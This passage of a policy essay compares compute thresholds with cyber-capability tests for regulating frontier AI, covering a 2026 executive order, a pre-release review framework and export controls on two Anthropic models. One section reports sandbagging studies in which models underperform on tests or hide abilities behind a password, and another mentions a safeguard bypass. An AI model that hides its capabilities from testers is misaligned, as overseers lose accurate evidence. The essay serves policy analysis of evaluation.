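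Even with evidence of attacks, the power would have taken effect slowly. Under the proposed text, a measure would be "imposed" as soon as the Secretary issued a determination, but no provider would have to act on it for 180 days. If the Secretary issued a determination against Norrvik on 4 June, the day the provider filed its report, the provider would not have to close the account until 1 December, six weeks after the training run would have finished.

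## Combining compute thresholds with tests of cyber capability

Officials would have learned from the reports in the 2024 proposal roughly how large a model was, but not whether it could hack. Testers can check this directly by giving the model hacking tasks. Since June 2026, US policy on the most advanced models has relied on tests of this kind instead of a count of operations. Tests can measure hacking ability much better than a count can, but they can be run only once the model exists and testers have access to it.

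### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order contains no figure for training compute. Section 3 instead creates a class of "covered frontier models", defined as those whose cyber capabilities reach a set level in a classified benchmarking process. The order gave agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to build that process and design a framework for working with developers.

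The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether this means choosing the level, deciding whether a particular model reaches it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both.

Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
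- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of government access, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The 30 days come before release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

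Taking part is voluntary for developers, and Section 3 of the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but they expect that companies that don't take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

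The order also places no duty on cloud providers. A foreign company could train a model on rented chips in Texas without anyone telling the NSA that the model existed.

### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published it, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either term. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

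Officials also encouraged companies to submit model versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. Testing these versions gives more accurate results, because post-training can greatly change a model's hacking ability, but the government doesn't get the results until the very end of development.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it excludes open models and focuses on the best products of American developers. Excluding open models is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most when a developer can't take the model back. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had already completed a simulated network attack in July. Its developer probably wouldn't have delayed release for a voluntary American framework, but the exclusion also covers open models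 from American companies, which might have agreed to wait.

A lawsuit has produced the best public evidence that the government is using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. These messages identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. No known public record shows where the NSA set the threshold or which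 models have reached it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. That seems sensible, because assessors with security clearances could check the NSA's work while keeping the test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models on them.

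### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, without using the voluntary framework, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

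Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos has some of those safeguards removed and was released to a smaller group. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to be reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the directive gave no details that could be used to check its account.

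Two weeks later, Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing them. According to Sobhan (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. In the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, before a full launch on 9 July (Fortune, 2026).

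The promise not to create a licensing system applies only to what section 3 of the order authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce used one of them to restrict exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its letter ending the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, states that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

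These critics are right about June. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and still had to withdraw the model. It is less clear how coercive the system has been since then, because there is no known second case. But the June case gives any American developer a strong reason to volunteer, because it wants to sell its model. The same pressure would do little to a foreign customer training a model for its own government's hackers, since that customer isn't planning a launch that could be delayed.

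### How a test of hacking skill works

Testers put the model in an isolated set of computers, along with software that passes the model's commands to the machines and returns the output. They give it a goal and a limit on how many tokens it can use, then check whether it succeeded. Most tests measure one of these abilities:

- **Finding vulnerabilities.** CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a model the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw. The model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, so an unrelated crash earns nothing.
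- **Writing exploits.** An exploit turns a flaw into something an attacker can use. Testers can grade the result: making a program crash is worth little, reading its protected memory is worth more, and running the attacker's own code on the machine is worth the most.
- **Completing an intrusion.** The model has to steal passwords and move from one machine to the next in a simulated network, such as AISI's range "The Last Ones". It gets partial credit for each step, even if it never finishes.

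When a model passes a test of cyber capability, the result is strong evidence of that capability because the model has actually done the task, although a real target might have defenders. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A model can fail by chance at a task it is able to complete. If it fails all ten attempts at a cyber range, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is below 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

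Test results also depend on the token limit, and an attacker may pay for more tokens than the testers allowed. In a study published in March 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens let models complete up to 59 per cent more steps. Better tools have a similar effect, and someone may build them after the test.

A test may understate a model's ability if the model refuses to attack anything, so testers need a version without safeguards. A developer could also train a model to perform below its ability on tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and found that further training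 on a few good examples was often enough to bring it out without the password. Testers therefore have a fair chance of uncovering a hidden skill, but only if the developer lets them train the model as well as use it.

Finally, tests become too easy as models improve. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5 per cent of them without hints. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model solved nearly all of them when given 30 attempts at each. A perfect score shows only the minimum level of a model's skill. If the NSA's threshold is above that level, the agency needs harder tests to apply the threshold. Scores on old challenges can also overstate a model's skill, because its training data may include published solutions.

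### Training compute and test results compared

| | Training compute | Test of hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer arrives | As a forecast before the run, then as a measurement during it | After training, with rough early results from unfinished versions |
| Who can measure it | The developer, or a cloud provider from chip-hours | Skilled testers with access to the model |
| Does the developer have to cooperate? | Not for an upper bound | Yes, unless the weights are public |
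| Typical false alarm | A huge model that can't hack | A model that has memorised the answers, or does well only against undefended targets |
| Typical miss | A small specialised model, or one that learned from a large teacher | A skilled model that testers gave poor tools or too few tokens, or that hid its ability |
| How it goes out of date | Developers need less compute for the same skill | Models reach the top score |

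If a developer cooperates fully, testing its model is a better way to decide whether the model is dangerous than applying a compute threshold. An afternoon of testing would be enough to show that a huge weather model isn't dangerous.

Compute thresholds are needed mainly because some developers won't submit their models for testing. If a foreign customer rents 16,000 chips, trains a model and never submits it, officials have no test result. The cloud provider still has a record of the chip-hours, which is enough to show that the customer may have trained a large model and that officials should ask about it. The June order doesn't cover this case, and no other current US rule requires the provider to report it.

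### Using compute to decide which models to test

Regulators can use a compute threshold to select the models that need a closer look, then use tests to identify which of those are dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute this way. Bommasani and colleagues' 2025 report for California also favoured combining compute with other measures over relying on it alone.

Biden's 2023 order came close to this design for domestic developers. It called for companies training models above its compute threshold to report the results of safety tests. For foreign cloud customers, it called only for a report on the training run.

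The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has high-impact capabilities. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The presumption puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, who is the only one with the model. It is the most useful part of the Act for an American rule, because it gives the government a default answer when a developer won't allow a test.

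An invented example shows how much that default matters. Suppose developers train 105 models in a year. Of these, 25 are dangerous, including 20 above the compute threshold, and 80 are harmless but also above the threshold. The tests correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous models they are run on and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Half the developers allow a test, except where the table gives a different share.

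| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 25 | Harmless models wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 20 | 80 |
| Threshold, then voluntary tests | 9 | 2 |
| Threshold, then tests, with a refusal counted as a positive result | 19 | 42 |
| The same, but every developer of a harmless model allows a test | 19 | 4 |

With voluntary tests, the government misses 16 of the 25 dangerous models, including ten whose developers refuse testing. A perfect test would raise the number caught from 9 to only 10. Counting refusals as positive results would instead raise it to 19 and give developers of harmless models a good reason to cooperate. Every version of the rule misses five dangerous models because they are below the compute threshold.

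### One run from contract to test

Suppose such a rule sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and requires tests before release. On 1 March, Norrvik, the fictional Swedish company from the earlier example, agrees to rent 16,000 H100s from April. The provider estimates that they will perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations by the end of June, so the run is reportable from the start. Norrvik later extends the run until 17 October for reinforcement learning.

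| When | Cloud provider | Norrvik | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 March | Checks who owns Norrvik and reports the deal | Declares the planned size and purpose of the run | Decides whether to require tests and reserves staff for them |
| End of June | Reports the chip-hours used in pre-training | Gives testers the pre-trained model | Runs early tests |
| 17 October to 16 November | Reports the final chip-hours | Gives testers the finished model without safeguards, and permission to train it further | Runs the full set of tests and decides |

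The provider's job hardly changes from the 2024 proposal. It doesn't have to judge whether the model can hack, which it has never been able to do. The report gives the government seven months to prepare before the finished model exists. The results of the early tests need careful interpretation, because a model that has just finished pre-training follows instructions poorly and may look much less capable than it will be in October.

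Testing is cheap compared with training. If Norrvik's model has 200 billion active parameters and performs two operations per parameter for each token, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. A thousand attempts take 4 × 10^22, less than a thousandth of the operations in pre-training. Even if the chips reach only 10 per cent of their 16-bit peak, that is about 112,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $200,000 at $1.80 an hour, compared with the $62 million value of Norrvik's first contract. The government would find paying for this computation easier than recruiting enough skilled testers and continuing to build ranges that the newest models can't easily complete.

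The arrangement could still fail in several ways. Norrvik might not want to give its unprotected model to an American intelligence agency. It might be more willing to accept a test by a European body under a common standard, but the NSA would then have to share a benchmark it has classified.

Norrvik could also copy the weights to Sweden on 17 October, putting the model out of the government's reach before it finishes its tests. Commerce might try to require an export licence for the weights, as it did for Anthropic's models, but it would have to act before it had the final results. Requiring Norrvik to keep the weights in the Texas data centre during the tests would address this in principle, but the rule would be hard to enforce. The provider would have to watch the network for an unauthorised copy, and an encrypted file of weights looks much like any other large file.

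A test result also applies only to the version tested. Norrvik could pass in November and spend December training the model to write exploits. That training might take less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so a rule that requires a new test only after a large run would miss it. If the provider had to report every small training job on the model, it would also have to report routine updates.

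### Compute alone, or no compute threshold

Some researchers would prohibit training runs above a compute limit even if tests found no dangerous abilities. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. One argument for a limit on compute alone is that testers can find only the abilities they think to look for. A dangerous model may also cause harm before anyone tests it, for example if someone steals the weights during training.

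This argument is much stronger for unfamiliar dangers than for hacking, which testers already know how to measure. A model could invent a method of attack that no benchmark includes, but it would very probably do well on the familiar tasks too. A ban at 10^24 operations would also stop many harmless projects. The argument does support a rule that only requires reports and keeps a record of large runs even when tests find no dangerous ability in the model, in case someone later finds one that the testers missed.

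Others would drop compute thresholds. Hooker doubts that any fixed number can keep up with changes in training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. A law could identify those developers by how much they spend on AI research, for example. Regulators would then not need to decide whether a teacher model's training counts towards its student's total, or whether a small update creates a new model, because the developer would have the same duties either way.

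A threshold based on a company's spending works well for a few famous companies whose spending is easy to estimate, but badly for a foreign customer that set up a company last month to rent chips for a single run. Such a company has no published accounts, and the people paying for it may have reasons to hide how much they spend elsewhere. The cloud provider knows only what the customer spends on the provider's own machines, and for a large training run that bill is mostly another measure of computing power.
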